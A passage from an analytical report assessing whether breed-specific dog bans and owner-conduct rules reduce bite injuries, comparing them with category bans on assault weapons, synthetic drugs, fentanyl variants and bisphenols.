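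About 206 people a year needed treatment in Odense before the ban, so a 2.8% fall would mean about six fewer people a year. Nilson and colleagues calculated how many years of data a simple before-and-after comparison would need to detect a fall in bites in public and private places. A 10% fall would take 20 years in one setting and 54 in the other, a 20% fall two and 13 years, and a 30% fall two and five. The paper gives the longer periods for private places, but the labels are probably reversed, because bites in public were rarer and so would need more years of data.

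Detecting a 2.8% fall would take about 13 times as long as detecting a 10% fall, or more than 250 years of Odense data in the easier setting. The Missouri study was much more precise, but its interval also just includes a 2.8% reduction. These studies are evidence against large effects on the total number of bites, but they provide almost no evidence about effects of the size a ban would probably have.

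By the same formula, removing the listed dogs would reduce injuries by at most those dogs' original share, even if a ban removed every one and nobody replaced them. In Aragón's cities that share was 5.3%. Removing the listed breeds could therefore explain Catalonia's 38% fall in admissions only if those breeds had caused at least 38% of admissions, and more if some of them remained. More likely, other owners also became more careful or something unrelated to the rules changed.

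The ban alone could more easily explain Winnipeg's 15% relative fall, but pit bulls would still need to have caused at least 15% of admissions. They may have, since a breed's share of severe bites can be much larger than its share of all bites. If banned dogs caused 30% of admissions, the same assumptions about removal and replacement would give a fall of 10.5%. Manitoba had about 36 admissions a year, so a province-wide ban would then have prevented about four of them, which would be hard to detect amid the usual yearly variation.

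Wyker and Gupta seem to understate what a ban can do. They estimate that if a breed caused 15% of bites, a government would have to ban 6,667 dogs to prevent one emergency visit a year. That number matches 15% of a rate of 100 visits per 100,000 residents, which is one visit for every 6,667 *residents*, not for every 6,667 dogs of the breed. If a town of 100,000 people had 1,500 of these dogs and they caused 15 visits a year, there would be one visit for every 100 dogs. Because replacement dogs could also bite, the town would have to ban more than 100 dogs to prevent one visit, but far fewer than 6,667.

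### Do the banned breeds cause worse injuries?

The case for a ban is strongest if the banned breeds cause much worse injuries when they bite, even if they don't bite more often. Doctors at a trauma centre in Texas found that patients attacked by pit bulls had more severe injuries, higher hospital bills and a higher risk of death than patients attacked by other dogs. But trauma centres treat the worst cases, so we can't tell from their records how often a pit bull bite is severe.

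*Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation* (Creedon and Ó'Súilleabháin, 2017) used a national survey in Ireland to collect reports of 140 bites, 40 by breeds on the Irish list and 100 by other dogs. Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Breed-Specific Legislation And Bite Injury Severity*, reports no significant difference between the two groups in how severe the bites were or how much medical care the victims needed.

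A survey of 140 reports could miss a large difference. If a fifth of the bites by unlisted dogs had needed hospital care, the survey could reliably detect a difference only if the proportion for listed dogs were more than twice as high. The Irish list includes German shepherds as well as pit bulls, so the average for listed dogs may hide differences between breeds. Because people volunteered their reports, the sample may not be representative of bites in general.

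People were much more likely to report a bite to the police if the dog belonged to a listed breed, so police records can exaggerate that breed's share of bites. A ban may increase this exaggeration by drawing attention to the breed. People also misidentify dogs' breeds, which adds errors to the records.

Deaths are less likely to go unreported, but they are so few that one or two attacks can change a breed's apparent risk. The Centre for Evidence-Based Regulation of Dangerous Dogs, which supports breed bans, told The Independent (*Number of dog attacks rose after XL Bully ban*) that XL Bullies were almost three times more likely to kill than any other breed. Such a rate depends on how many XL Bullies there are, and the UK government's first estimate was far too low.

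### The XL Bully ban

The American XL Bully is a large type of dog that was not formally recognised as a breed in the UK. In September 2023, the environment secretary announced that the government would ban it. The announcement, published by the UK's environment department (Defra) as *Environment Secretary on the XL Bully ban* (2023), said that fatal and serious attacks had risen sharply that year and that XL Bullies were disproportionately involved.

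Since 1 February 2024, people in England and Wales have needed a certificate of exemption to keep an XL Bully. Scotland adopted similar rules later that year, and Northern Ireland followed. Owners had to register and neuter their dogs, insure themselves against injuries to others, and use a muzzle and lead in public. The law therefore bans new dogs as a category but lets existing owners keep theirs if they meet these duties.

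Defra initially expected about 10,000 XL Bullies, but owners registered more than 50,000, according to *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2025) by the Animal Sentience Committee, which advises the government on animal welfare. Defra's *XL Bully dogs* (2026) reports that 55,837 dogs in England and Wales had certificates on 22 January 2026, excluding dogs that had died or left the country.

Two years after it began, the ban had removed only a small part of the registered population, so most of its early effect would have to come from muzzles and leads in public. Suppose XL Bullies caused 8% of dog bites, 28% of those bites happened in public, as in Odense, and muzzles prevented 90% of the bites in public. The total number of dog bites would then fall by about 2%. Attacks in homes would continue until the existing dogs died, unless the publicity led owners to take more care.

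The government has since dropped the requirement for owners to have liability insurance, effective 1 July 2026, according to the veterinary charity PDSA (2026). From 1 November, it also became illegal to leave a young child alone with an XL Bully or another banned dog. This rule applies inside the home, where dogs do not have to be muzzled.

Elliott, reporting for the radio station LBC, cited Daily Mirror figures showing that police recorded 16,040 offences of out-of-control dogs causing injury in 2020 and 29,400 in 2025. The article said that attacks had kept rising despite the ban. But police in England and Wales had already recorded 30,539 offences in 2023, according to *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, a 2026 review of dog-bite risk assessment. These sources may not count the same things, but if they do, the whole increase came before the ban.

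The table shows these figures alongside one police force's count and the available figures for deaths. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

| Measure | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks or injury offences, national (mixed sources) | 16,040 | – | 30,539 | 31,920 | 29,400 |
| Injury offences, Cleveland | 182 | 222 | 278 | 364 | 508 |
| Deaths, safety charity's count | – | 6 | 20 | – | – |
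| Deaths, official count by registration date | – | – | 15 | 8 by mid-November | – |

The national figure for 2024 comes from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a safety charity, as reported in Newswav's *Fatal dog bites soar by more than 200 per cent*. The local figures, from Cleveland Police, have the advantage of using one offence code throughout. They doubled between 2019 and 2023, before the ban, and rose another 83% over the next two years. Cleveland is a single small force, and its records do not separate XL Bullies from other dogs.

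Changes in what gets recorded make the trend harder to interpret, and may raise or lower the count. Devon and Cornwall Police warned that its figures for certain dog offences would probably drop or stop after 14 November 2022, because forces need not record those offences as crimes. The Centre for Evidence-Based Regulation of Dangerous Dogs argued that newer guidance for prosecutors had increased the count by including attacks on other dogs.

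England had 10,678 hospital admissions of people bitten or struck by a dog in 2023/24, according to a health minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs* (2025). RoSPA gives a higher figure for the same period, 12,423, up 11% on the previous year. Ten of the 12 months from April 2023 to March 2024 came before the ban, so neither figure is evidence that it failed, though both are useful as a baseline.

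RoSPA counted six deaths from dog attacks in 2022 and 20 in 2023. *XL bully ban repeats past failures, says leading vet* (Webb, 2024) reports official figures, presented at a vets' conference, of 15 deaths in 2023 and eight in 2024 up to mid-November. David Martin, head of animal welfare at the veterinary company IVC Evidensia, objected that these figures used the dates of inquests and death certificates. He saw little difference between the two years when he counted deaths by the date of the attack.

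Chance could explain a change of this size even if the official figures used the right dates. If the underlying rate stayed at 10 deaths a year, the actual number would usually fall between 4 and 17. The government also acted after an exceptionally bad year, so the next year would probably have been better even without a new law.

A count of deaths by type of dog would be a better test, since the ban could reduce deaths from banned breeds while deaths from other dogs rose. But the standard medical code for a dog bite does not include the breed, and the Animal Sentience Committee found no reliable national data on bites by breed. The committee recommended better recording of dog attacks and supported something like an inquest after a bite, to establish the kind of dog and what led to the attack.

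The Centre for Evidence-Based Regulation of Dangerous Dogs, which supports the ban, said the ban had stopped sales of XL Bullies and prevented attacks in public. The group accepted that education and responsible ownership were important but thought they worked less well without breed bans. Registration is useful even before the number of dogs falls because, as the government's chief vet said in *A year on since the XL Bully ban* (Middlemiss, 2025), it lets officials know where these dogs are and who is responsible for them.

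Critics think the law addresses the wrong cause. Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, argues that it should deal with irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation instead of a dog's breed or appearance (Mansfield, 2026, *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*). A coalition of animal welfare groups made much the same case in April (Webb, 2026, *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny*). The government replied that the ban protected the public but that continuing attacks showed the need to do more.

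Martin said that XL Bully prices had collapsed, but his main worry was that people who wanted an intimidating dog were starting to buy other large, aggressive breeds instead. If he is right, the last term in the formula shrinks, and the ban may prevent few injuries even after the present dogs have died. He also said that the ban had done nothing about fatal attacks, but nobody could know that after only nine months.

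The ban has also been expensive. The Animal Sentience Committee cites a police estimate that kennel and vet bills for seized dogs would exceed £25 million by the end of the 2024/25 financial year, a 500% increase. The committee thought that some of the money spent on enforcement might have done more for public safety elsewhere. Even if a ban prevents some severe attacks, its benefits have to be compared with what the police could have achieved by spending the same money on dangerous dogs of all breeds.

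## Did dog laws aimed at owners' conduct do better?

The evidence does not show that they did. In Calgary, the best-known example, the rate of recorded bites roughly halved after the city adopted a new bylaw for all pet owners in 2006. But the figures include no comparison city, and the rate later rose again. Maher (2024) reviewed dog control policy in 45 countries for the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, and found few evaluations of any approach and little reliable data on bites.

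The poor results of breed bans count against the bans but don't show that regulating owners works, although critics often cite them as a reason to do so. Conduct rules have to be tested in the same way as bans, by comparing places with and without them and allowing for existing trends and changes in reporting.

### Licences, leashes and fines in Calgary

Calgary's bylaw requires owners to license every dog aged three months or older and to keep it on a leash away from home, except in marked areas. Fines are higher for more serious attacks. The city also encourages licensing, for example by driving licensed lost dogs straight home. *The Responsible Pet Ownership Model* (National Canine Research Council, 2016) presents Calgary as a success and reports that owners had licensed about 89% of the city's dogs by 2012.

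The table uses counts from City of Calgary's *Information for Australian Parliament (Victoria)*, with rates calculated from the city's population figures.

| Year | Confirmed bites | Bites per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 621 | 99 |
| 2000 | 251 | 29 |
| 2005 | 253 | 26 |
| 2006 (bylaw begins) | 199 | 20 |
| 2008 | 145 | 14 |
| 2009 (severity scale begins) | 58 | 5 |
| 2012 | 203 | 18 |
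| 2014 | 252 | 21 |

Most of the fall since 1985 came before the bylaw, and other cities had similar declines. Between the early 1970s and 2011, reported bites fell from 37,488 to 3,557 in New York and from 11,932 to 1,931 in Chicago, according to a chart in *Repealing Breed-Specific Legislation*, a campaign guide from Humane World for Animals.

The best evidence for the bylaw is the drop in the rate just after it began. The rate had stayed between 25 and 32 from 2000 to 2005, with no clear downward trend, then fell to 13 in 2007 and 14 in 2008.

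The further drop in 2009 is harder to trust because the city began grading incidents on a six-level scale that year. City of Calgary's *Dog owners reminded that with ownership comes responsibility* (2013) counts as bites only incidents at level 3 and above, in which the dog's teeth punctured the skin. If the earlier counts included less severe contact, part of the drop came from the change in definition.

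Recorded bites then more than quadrupled in five years. The city attributes the rise to better reporting, because people had rarely reported bites at home and officers had begun to work more closely with hospitals and the police. This is plausible, but if so, reporting may have been unusually low when the figures looked best. Better reporting also doesn't explain all the city's data. Total reports of dog aggression were only 4% higher in 2014 than in 2010, while the number that officers confirmed rose by 53%, so officers may also have changed how they investigated or classified incidents.

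Recorded bites in Calgary rose from 58 in 2009 to 203 in 2012, while the original programme was still running. The National Canine Research Council attributes the worsening results to changes in the city's core programmes after 2012, but those changes can't explain the earlier rise. According to later figures that the city gave Maher, bites peaked at 243 in 2016 and had fallen to 165 in 2021. The 2021 figure is about 12 per 100,000 people, well below the rate before the bylaw, though the definitions may differ.

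A city with a ban has had similar results. Claims Journal (2014) reported that police in Sioux City, Iowa, responded to 37% fewer bite complaints in 2013 than in 2007, after the city banned new pit bulls and required owners to put down dogs that bite. Sioux City's record is nearly as persuasive as evidence for a ban as Calgary's is for conduct rules.

The effect of licensing is also hard to separate from the kind of owner who gets a licence. Between 2012 and 2014, 31% of the dogs in Calgary's bite records were unlicensed, compared with 11% to 19% of all dogs in the city. Unlicensed dogs bit roughly two to four times as often as licensed ones. But careful owners are probably more likely both to buy a licence and to control their dogs, so licensing the remaining dogs might not make them any safer.

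Leash and confinement rules are more directly linked to safety, since a dog can only bite people it can reach. Sacks, Gilchrist and colleagues (2000) found that 24% of fatal dog attacks in the United States from 1979 to 1998 involved loose dogs away from their owners' property, while less than 1% involved a restrained dog away from home. But 58% of the deaths involved unrestrained dogs on their owners' property, where an ordinary leash law does not apply. In Calgary, the owner was in charge of the dog in 73% of bites, so stopping dogs from roaming would not prevent most bites.

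### Comparing cities

Clarke and Fraser (2013), in *Animal control measures and their relationship to the reported incidence*, surveyed 36 Canadian municipalities, 22 of which supplied bite figures. The number of tickets for dog offences ranged from 0.1 to 83 per 10,000 people. Reported bites ranged from 0 to 9 per 10,000, with a median of 1.9.

Places with more tickets, licences, staff and money generally had more reported bites. Clarke acknowledged in an earlier thesis, *A survey of urban Canadian animal control practices*, that the researchers had expected the opposite. But the places with the most tickets had far fewer reported bites than a straight line through the data would predict. A curve that rises and then bends downwards explained about half of the variation.

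Clarke and Fraser suggest that enforcement encourages people to report bites and, once it is very active, also prevents bites. Imagine three cities of the same size. In the first, officers write few tickets, dogs bite 200 people a year, and 10% of victims report it, making 20 reports. In the second, more ticketing reduces bites to 190, but 20% of victims report them, making 38 reports. In the third, very heavy ticketing reduces bites to 100, and 25% of victims report them, making 25 reports. As ticketing increases, reported bites rise and then fall, even though actual bites fall throughout.

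The interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The downward part of the curve depends on the few cities with very heavy ticketing, and one or two unusual cities among the 22 could produce it. The survey also compared cities at a single point in time, so it could not show whether bites fell when a city started writing more tickets. *Barriers and opportunities for improving dog bite prevention and dog management practices* reports that the bite figures date from 2003 to 2005, so they cannot test Calgary's 2006 bylaw. Cities with and without breed rules had similar rates of reported bites, but that finding has the same weaknesses.

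Reported bites may be too small a share of all bites to show how often dogs bite. CTV News described a University of Guelph survey in Ontario in which nearly 11% of urban households had someone bitten in the previous year, mostly by unleashed dogs. Assuming 2.5 people per household and one victim in each affected household, that is about 440 people in every 10,000, more than 200 times Clarke and Fraser's median. The survey presumably included nips that few people would report. Still, if reporting rose from one bite in 200 to one in 100, the official count would double even if dogs bit no more often.

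Evidence from a programme in New South Wales, Australia, comes closer to a controlled comparison. *Evaluation of a Dog Population Management Intervention* found that recorded dog attacks fell significantly in three council areas after the programme began, while the statewide rate stayed at about 0.6 per 1,000 people. But the programme offered services, including sterilising dogs, and did not change the law. Three areas are also too few to rule out local causes.

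### Restrictions after a first incident

Some laws impose restrictions only after a particular dog has behaved badly. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, sorts "potentially dangerous" dogs into four levels. A loose dog that menaces someone is level 1, and one that injures another domestic animal is level 2. A confined dog that bites a person is level 3. Level 4 covers a loose dog that bites a person or kills an animal, and a level 3 dog that bites a person again.

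The restrictions increase with the level. Owners must restrain a level 1 dog outdoors, and must keep a level 3 or 4 dog in a secure enclosure and muzzle it when it goes out. The county can also require the owner to take a course and buy insurance. Dogs that kill or seriously injure someone form a separate category, and the county usually has them put down.

An owner can get a dog's dangerous label removed through good conduct. Multnomah County's *Dangerous and Potentially Dangerous Dogs* says that owners who follow the rules can apply to have a dog declassified after one year without an incident at levels 1 and 2, or two years at levels 3 and 4. In *Gross v. Multnomah County*, an Oregon appeal court held that an owner whose dog bites violates the county's rule against permitting such behaviour only if there was also some human action or behaviour, which can include carelessness.

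Graded restrictions could prevent a large share of severe bites if warning signs are common and people report them. In Calgary, 48% of dogs that inflicted level 4 or 5 bites, the most severe short of death, had a history of aggression. If officials knew about half of those dogs in advance and restrictions prevented 70% of their severe bites (both figures are guesses), severe bites would fall by about 17% (48% × 50% × 70%). That is much more than a ban on breeds that cause 5% of bites could achieve.

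Maher found no review of Multnomah's law or its current approach. A low rate of repeat bites among classified dogs would not be enough to show that the law worked, because many dogs that bite once would never bite again anyway, and dogs that the county has put down cannot bite again. A useful study would compare restricted dogs with dogs that had behaved similarly in a place without such restrictions.

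### Training and testing owners

Vienna tries to improve owners' conduct before anything goes wrong. Since 2019, people who have not kept a dog in the past two years have had to take a four-hour, €40 course before getting one. Owners of 12 listed breeds must also pass a test within three months and retake it every two years. If they fail repeatedly, they lose the dog. The course is a conduct rule for all new owners, but whether an owner must take the test depends on the dog's breed.

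There is some reason to focus on new owners. More than half of the dogs that bit people in Calgary in 2021 had been with their owners for two years or less, though some of those owners may have had other dogs before.

Maher found no recent evaluation of Vienna's rules. Even a clear fall in bites would be hard to attribute to the course, because the city also requires all dogs to wear a muzzle or a leash in public and all owners to have liability insurance. Experienced owners are exempt from the course, which allows a possible test. If the course works, bites by new owners' dogs should have fallen after 2019 compared with bites by exempt owners' dogs.

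### Making owners pay for bites

Liability law regulates conduct by making owners pay for harm. FindLaw explains that under a "one free bite" rule, an owner is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous. Under strict liability, the owner pays even for a first bite that nobody could have foreseen.

Oregon combines strict liability with the one-free-bite rule. According to the law firm Goldberg & Loren, owners are strictly liable for economic losses, but to be compensated for pain and suffering, a victim must prove that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Suppose a dog with no history of aggression bites a visitor, who loses $20,000 in medical bills and wages and suffers pain that a court values at $50,000. The owner would owe $70,000 under full strict liability, $20,000 under Oregon's rule and nothing under the one-free-bite rule, unless the visitor could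 prove carelessness.

Strict liability should encourage owners to take care before a dog's first bite. The one-free-bite rule gives them less reason to, and may even discourage them from finding out whether their dog is dangerous. But insurance weakens the incentive to take care if careful and careless owners pay the same premium. US home insurers paid $1.57 billion on 22,658 dog-related claims in 2024, an average of $69,272 per claim. These payments helped victims, but to find out whether liability prevents bites, researchers would need to compare bites in states that changed their rule with bites in states that did not.

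### Places that dropped breed rules

The Netherlands abolished its breed law after a government-commissioned study. According to the National Canine Research Council's *Breed-Specific Legislation*, the researchers found that eight of the ten most popular breeds were also among the most common biters. Removing the main biters would therefore have meant removing the country's favourite dogs. *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (Schiavone, 2016) reports that the researchers advised the government to teach people about dog behaviour instead. The study came before the repeal and was a reason for it, so it could not measure the repeal's results.

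Italy once restricted 92 breeds and replaced the list with breed-neutral rules in 2009. A study in Florence found that an earlier breed law from 2003 had made no remarkable difference to bites. It doesn't show whether the 2009 rules did any better.

Since 1 January 2020, Washington State has required towns with breed bans to exempt any dog that passes a behaviour test, according to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Regulation of Dog Breeds*. Some towns added the exemption and others abolished their breed rules. The test is useful because it assesses an individual dog before it has bitten anyone. But only owners of restricted breeds have a reason to take it, so the law does nothing about dangerous dogs of other breeds. The law's effect would also be hard to measure, because within a few months of its start the pandemic changed how much time people spent at home with their dogs.

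Denver overturned its pit bull ban in 2020, after three decades, and Overland Park, Kansas, ended its restrictions in 2021. Humane World for Animals cites a University of Denver study that put the cost of enforcing Denver's ban at nearly $6 million. The savings would be a good reason for repeal if the ban prevented few injuries, but they do not show that people became safer afterwards.

### The limits of conduct rules

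Restrictions imposed after a dog's first bite cannot prevent that bite, and in Calgary, 52% of dogs that inflicted level 4 or 5 bites had no recorded history of aggression. After three dogs killed an elderly woman in the city, their owners faced fines of up to $120,000. Such fines may make other owners more careful, but many people do not believe their own dog would attack anyone.

Conduct rules also require continuous enforcement. Calgary's officers told Maher that they had too few staff and that serious attacks and other public order work left them less time to check licences or patrol parks. Proving that a particular dog is dangerous can be expensive. Three hearings in 2013 cost the city about 235,000 Canadian dollars, an average of 78,000 each, including shelter for the dogs.

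Owners must know about a rule before it can change their behaviour. In 2014 the UK extended its offence of having a dog dangerously out of control to private property, including the owner's home, with an exception for attacks on trespassers there. According to a paper summarised by Faunalytics, the government did not publicise the change clearly enough to make owners more responsible. The paper adds that prosecution gives victims some redress, but safety would improve only if there were fewer attacks.

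Besides banning certain breeds, the UK's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 made it an offence to let any dog be dangerously out of control in a public place. The doubling of hospital admissions in England under the Act is therefore as much evidence against the conduct offence as against the breed ban.

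## What happened when guns, drugs and chemicals were banned by category?

Producers usually replaced the banned item with a similar one. How easily they could do this depended on how lawmakers had defined the category. The US assault weapons ban defined many guns by fittings that manufacturers could leave off. Early drug bans named single molecules that chemists could alter, and rules on bisphenol A covered only that chemical, though similar ones were available. Wider definitions made substitution harder, but they did not always reduce the harm.

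A category rule may work better when its defining feature causes the harm and is hard to change, and worse when the feature is superficial. This explanation fits much, but not all, of the evidence from guns, drugs and chemicals.

### The US assault weapons ban

From September 1994 to September 2004, federal law banned the manufacture, sale and possession of certain semi-automatic guns, which fire one bullet per trigger pull and then load the next. The law named 18 models and also covered other semi-automatic guns with two or more military-style features (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*). For rifles that took detachable magazines, these features were a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash hider and a grenade launcher. The law also banned most magazines that held more than 10 rounds.

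Most of the listed features had little to do with how the gun fired. If a rifle had a pistol grip and a bayonet mount, its manufacturer could usually make it legal by removing the mount. An earlier draft of the law would have banned "substantial substitutes" for the named guns as well as exact copies, but legislators dropped that wording to win more support.

Manufacturers got around the ban by selling modified versions of the banned guns. Intratec, whose TEC-9 pistol was the assault weapon that criminals used most, brought out the AB-10, for "after ban". It had no threaded barrel or barrel shroud but was otherwise identical and accepted the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines. Colt sold a version of its AR-15 rifle without the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet mount. The industry had marketed more than a million post-ban versions by July 2004, according to *New Study Reveals More Than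 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004), from the gun control group Violence Policy Center.

The approaching ban also increased the supply of the guns it was meant to restrict. Assault rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995, and manufacturers increased production before the ban took effect. By 1996 prices had returned to their old level. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies* (2020) found limited evidence that sales and prices generally rise before a ban on assault weapons or large magazines.

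After the 1994 US assault weapons ban, production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51% between 1993–94 and 1996–97, then rose by 156% by 1999–2000, to about 25% above its level during the rush before the ban. Production of assault pistols and their legal versions fell by 80% in the first period and by another 35% in the second. Part of the first drop was a general slump, since handgun production as a whole fell by 47%, but assault pistols still lost about 60% of their share of the handgun market. Koper and colleagues suggest that rifle owners, who mostly hunted or shot for sport, were content without the military features, whereas buyers of assault pistols were not.

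After the ban, assault weapons' share of gun crime fell by 17% to 72% in six cities, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. But in the four cities with data on magazines, the use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. The law had exempted guns and magazines made before it took effect, including roughly 25 million large magazines, and importers brought in another 4.7 million old ones between 1995 and 2000. Koper and colleagues therefore could not clearly credit the ban with any of the decline in US gun violence.

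The gun ban could not have greatly reduced total gun crime because assault weapons were used in only a small share of it. Breed bans can't greatly reduce total dog bites for the same reason. Most studies found that assault weapons were used in about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, and none found a share above 8%. A 72% fall in a 2% share would remove 1.4% of gun crimes, and only if none of the offenders used another gun instead.

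Large magazines were in 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime, so limiting them had more potential. But a study of handgun attacks in one city found that the attacker fired more than 10 shots in only 3% of shootings, which accounted for almost 5% of the people hit. A 10-round limit might have spared some of those victims but not all, since an attacker can still fire 10 shots and reload.

### Gun bans compared with rules on owners

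The research organisation RAND (2026) spent a decade reviewing evidence on 18 types of US gun policy. The final edition of its review draws on 207 studies and rates the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. These ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

Most of the ratings in the table come from a summary in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). The two homicide ratings for bans come from RAND's conclusion, as quoted by NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

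| Rule | Harm it might reduce | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | All homicides and firearm homicides | Inconclusive |
| Large-magazine ban | All homicides and firearm homicides | Inconclusive |
| Large-magazine ban | Mass shootings, in number or deaths | Limited |
| Safe storage | Firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among the young | Supportive |
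| Background checks by licensed dealers | Firearm homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks on private sales | All homicides | Moderate |
| No guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders | Homicides of intimate partners | Moderate |

Safe-storage laws regulate conduct, because owners can keep any legal gun if they lock it away from children. The domestic-violence rule is harder to classify. It is a ban in that even a careful person must give up every gun, but it applies only after a court issues an order against that person. This makes it more like Multnomah County's restrictions on dogs that have already bitten than like a pit bull ban.

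The evidence for the domestic-violence rule is stronger where the law also requires people to hand in guns they already own. Nass reported in *State Gun-Surrender Laws Linked to Lower Rates of Fatal Domestic Violence* that intimate-partner homicides were 9.7% less common in the 14 states with such a requirement than in the other 36, and intimate-partner homicides committed with guns were 14% less common. Other policies in the 14 states may account for some of the difference.

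RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* warns against treating the inconclusive ratings as a sign that bans fail to control crime, as NRA-ILA does, because weak evidence often reflects poor data and too little research. If an assault weapons ban prevented 1% of gun homicides, researchers would struggle to detect the effect. Storage laws are easier to evaluate because they target a group of deaths that they could plausibly reduce by a lot. The ratings support choosing storage laws first more strongly than they support the view that bans are useless.

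The evidence for bans is stronger for mass shootings. The campaign group Everytown Research's *339 gun deaths from mass public shootings* cites an estimate that continuing the federal ban would have prevented 30 shootings and 339 deaths. The estimate covers the bans on guns and magazines together, so it can't show which mattered. A Rockefeller Institute policy brief (2021) examined them separately and found that magazine bans showed promise in reducing the number of victims, while assault weapon bans did not appear to affect how often mass public shootings happened. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) also upgraded its rating of the evidence for magazine bans to "limited".

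This partly supports defining a category by what makes it dangerous. Magazine capacity affects how many people an attacker can shoot before reloading, while a bayonet mount does not. The federal government moved toward this kind of definition in 1998, when it stopped imports of 58 more kinds of rifle that lacked the listed military features but could take large magazines made for military rifles.

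About a dozen states still have assault weapon bans. The Supreme Court heard challenges to bans in Connecticut and the Chicago area on 2 December 2026, and the justices seemed divided, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second Amendment* (2026).

### Banning one drug or a chemical family

Most drug laws list forbidden substances by name, so a chemist can change a few atoms and make an unlisted drug with much the same effect. Synthetic cannabinoids, which sellers spray on dried plants and market as "Spice" or "K2", act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, often more strongly. In March 2011 the US Drug Enforcement Administration banned five of them, including JWH-018. Sellers moved to AM-2201, which is JWH-018 with a fluorine atom in place of one hydrogen.

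In July 2012 Congress banned five chemical families of synthetic cannabinoids, and sellers moved to XLR-11, which belonged to none of them. That year, doctors in several states treated users of these drugs for sudden kidney damage, and investigators found XLR-11 in several of the cases. A replacement can therefore be more dangerous than the drug it replaces, especially when nobody has studied it.

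Since 1986, US prosecutors have been able to treat a drug as illegal if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a banned one and the seller intends people to consume it. But they have to prove the similarity in court, often with chemists testifying on both sides. A ban on a defined chemical class avoids that argument, though it gives producers a precise boundary to work around.

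In July 2021, China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class. Much of the world's supply had originated there. The ban defined the class by seven basic molecular structures, and forensic laboratories were soon finding OXIZIDs, cannabinoids built on a structure outside those seven.

Class bans did better against variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller that is also sold illegally. The United States temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances in February 2018. China, which had listed 25 fentanyl drugs individually, banned the whole class from May 2019. The HALT Fentanyl Act made the American ban permanent in July 2025. It covers substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule, such as replacing a ring or attaching certain groups of atoms.

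The Act has no potency test, so it covers variants that turn out to be weak or inactive as well as those that can kill in tiny doses. Congress tried to limit the harm to research by making it easier for scientists to register to study these variants.

The banned variants became much rarer. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police and customs officers came across far fewer new variants after the 2018 order. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States also dropped sharply after China's ban.

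US overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, kept rising, from about 36,000 in 2019 to 71,000 in 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Mexican criminal groups had taken over production, using ingredients bought largely from Chinese suppliers. The class ban on variants could not have prevented most of these deaths, because fentanyl itself was already a controlled drug. In ten states in late 2016, the CDC found fentanyl variants in only 14% of opioid overdose deaths, and some of those victims had also taken ordinary fentanyl.

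The later fall in deaths does not show that class bans work either. Synthetic opioid deaths fell to about 48,000 in 2024, five years after China's ban and before the HALT Fentanyl Act. Researchers have suggested other causes, including wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone, better access to treatment and a weaker drug supply. Deaths might have been even higher without the class bans, but there is no comparison country from which to estimate the difference.

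Sellers could also switch to opioids outside the fentanyl family, such as nitazenes, which a Swiss drug company developed in the 1950s but never brought to market. Their molecular structure differs from fentanyl's, but they act on the same receptors and some are stronger. One of them, isotonitazene, began appearing in the illegal supply in 2019. By 2023, according to the European Union's drugs agency, nitazenes were involved in nearly half of Estonia's drug deaths and more than a quarter of Latvia's.

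The timing fits substitution but does not prove it. European dealers may also have wanted a replacement for heroin after the Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan in 2022. The UK and China banned nitazenes as a class in 2025.

### Bisphenols and PFAS

Bisphenol A (BPA), which can imitate the hormone oestrogen, is used in hard plastics, food-can linings and the coating on till receipts. Canada and the European Union banned it from baby bottles around 2010, and since January 2020 the EU has limited it to less than 0.02% of receipt paper by weight.

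Many manufacturers replaced bisphenol A (BPA) with bisphenol S (BPS). Both molecules have two phenol rings joined by a bridge, which contains carbon in BPA and sulphur in BPS. The rings help the molecule attach to oestrogen receptors, so BPS still mimics oestrogen despite its different bridge. Rochester and Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory and animal studies in 2015 and found that BPS had on average about a third of BPA's oestrogenic strength. Another substitute, bisphenol F, was about as strong as BPA.

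Replacing BPA with the same amount of BPS would therefore reduce this one effect by about two-thirds, although BPS may have others. The US national health survey found BPS in about 90% of urine samples in 2013 and 2014. No one has shown that the switch improved people's health.

The EU has since widened its rule for materials that touch food. A regulation adopted in December 2024 bans BPA and restricts other bisphenols that regulators have classified as hazardous. The rule now depends on both chemical structure and evidence of harm. Bisphenols that prove safe are exempt, but so is any new one until regulators have studied and classified it.

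The same argument is going on over PFAS, a much larger group of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals. Each has at least one carbon atom whose usual hydrogen atoms have all been replaced by fluorine. The carbon-fluorine bond is very strong, which makes PFAS useful in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, but also prevents them from breaking down in the environment.

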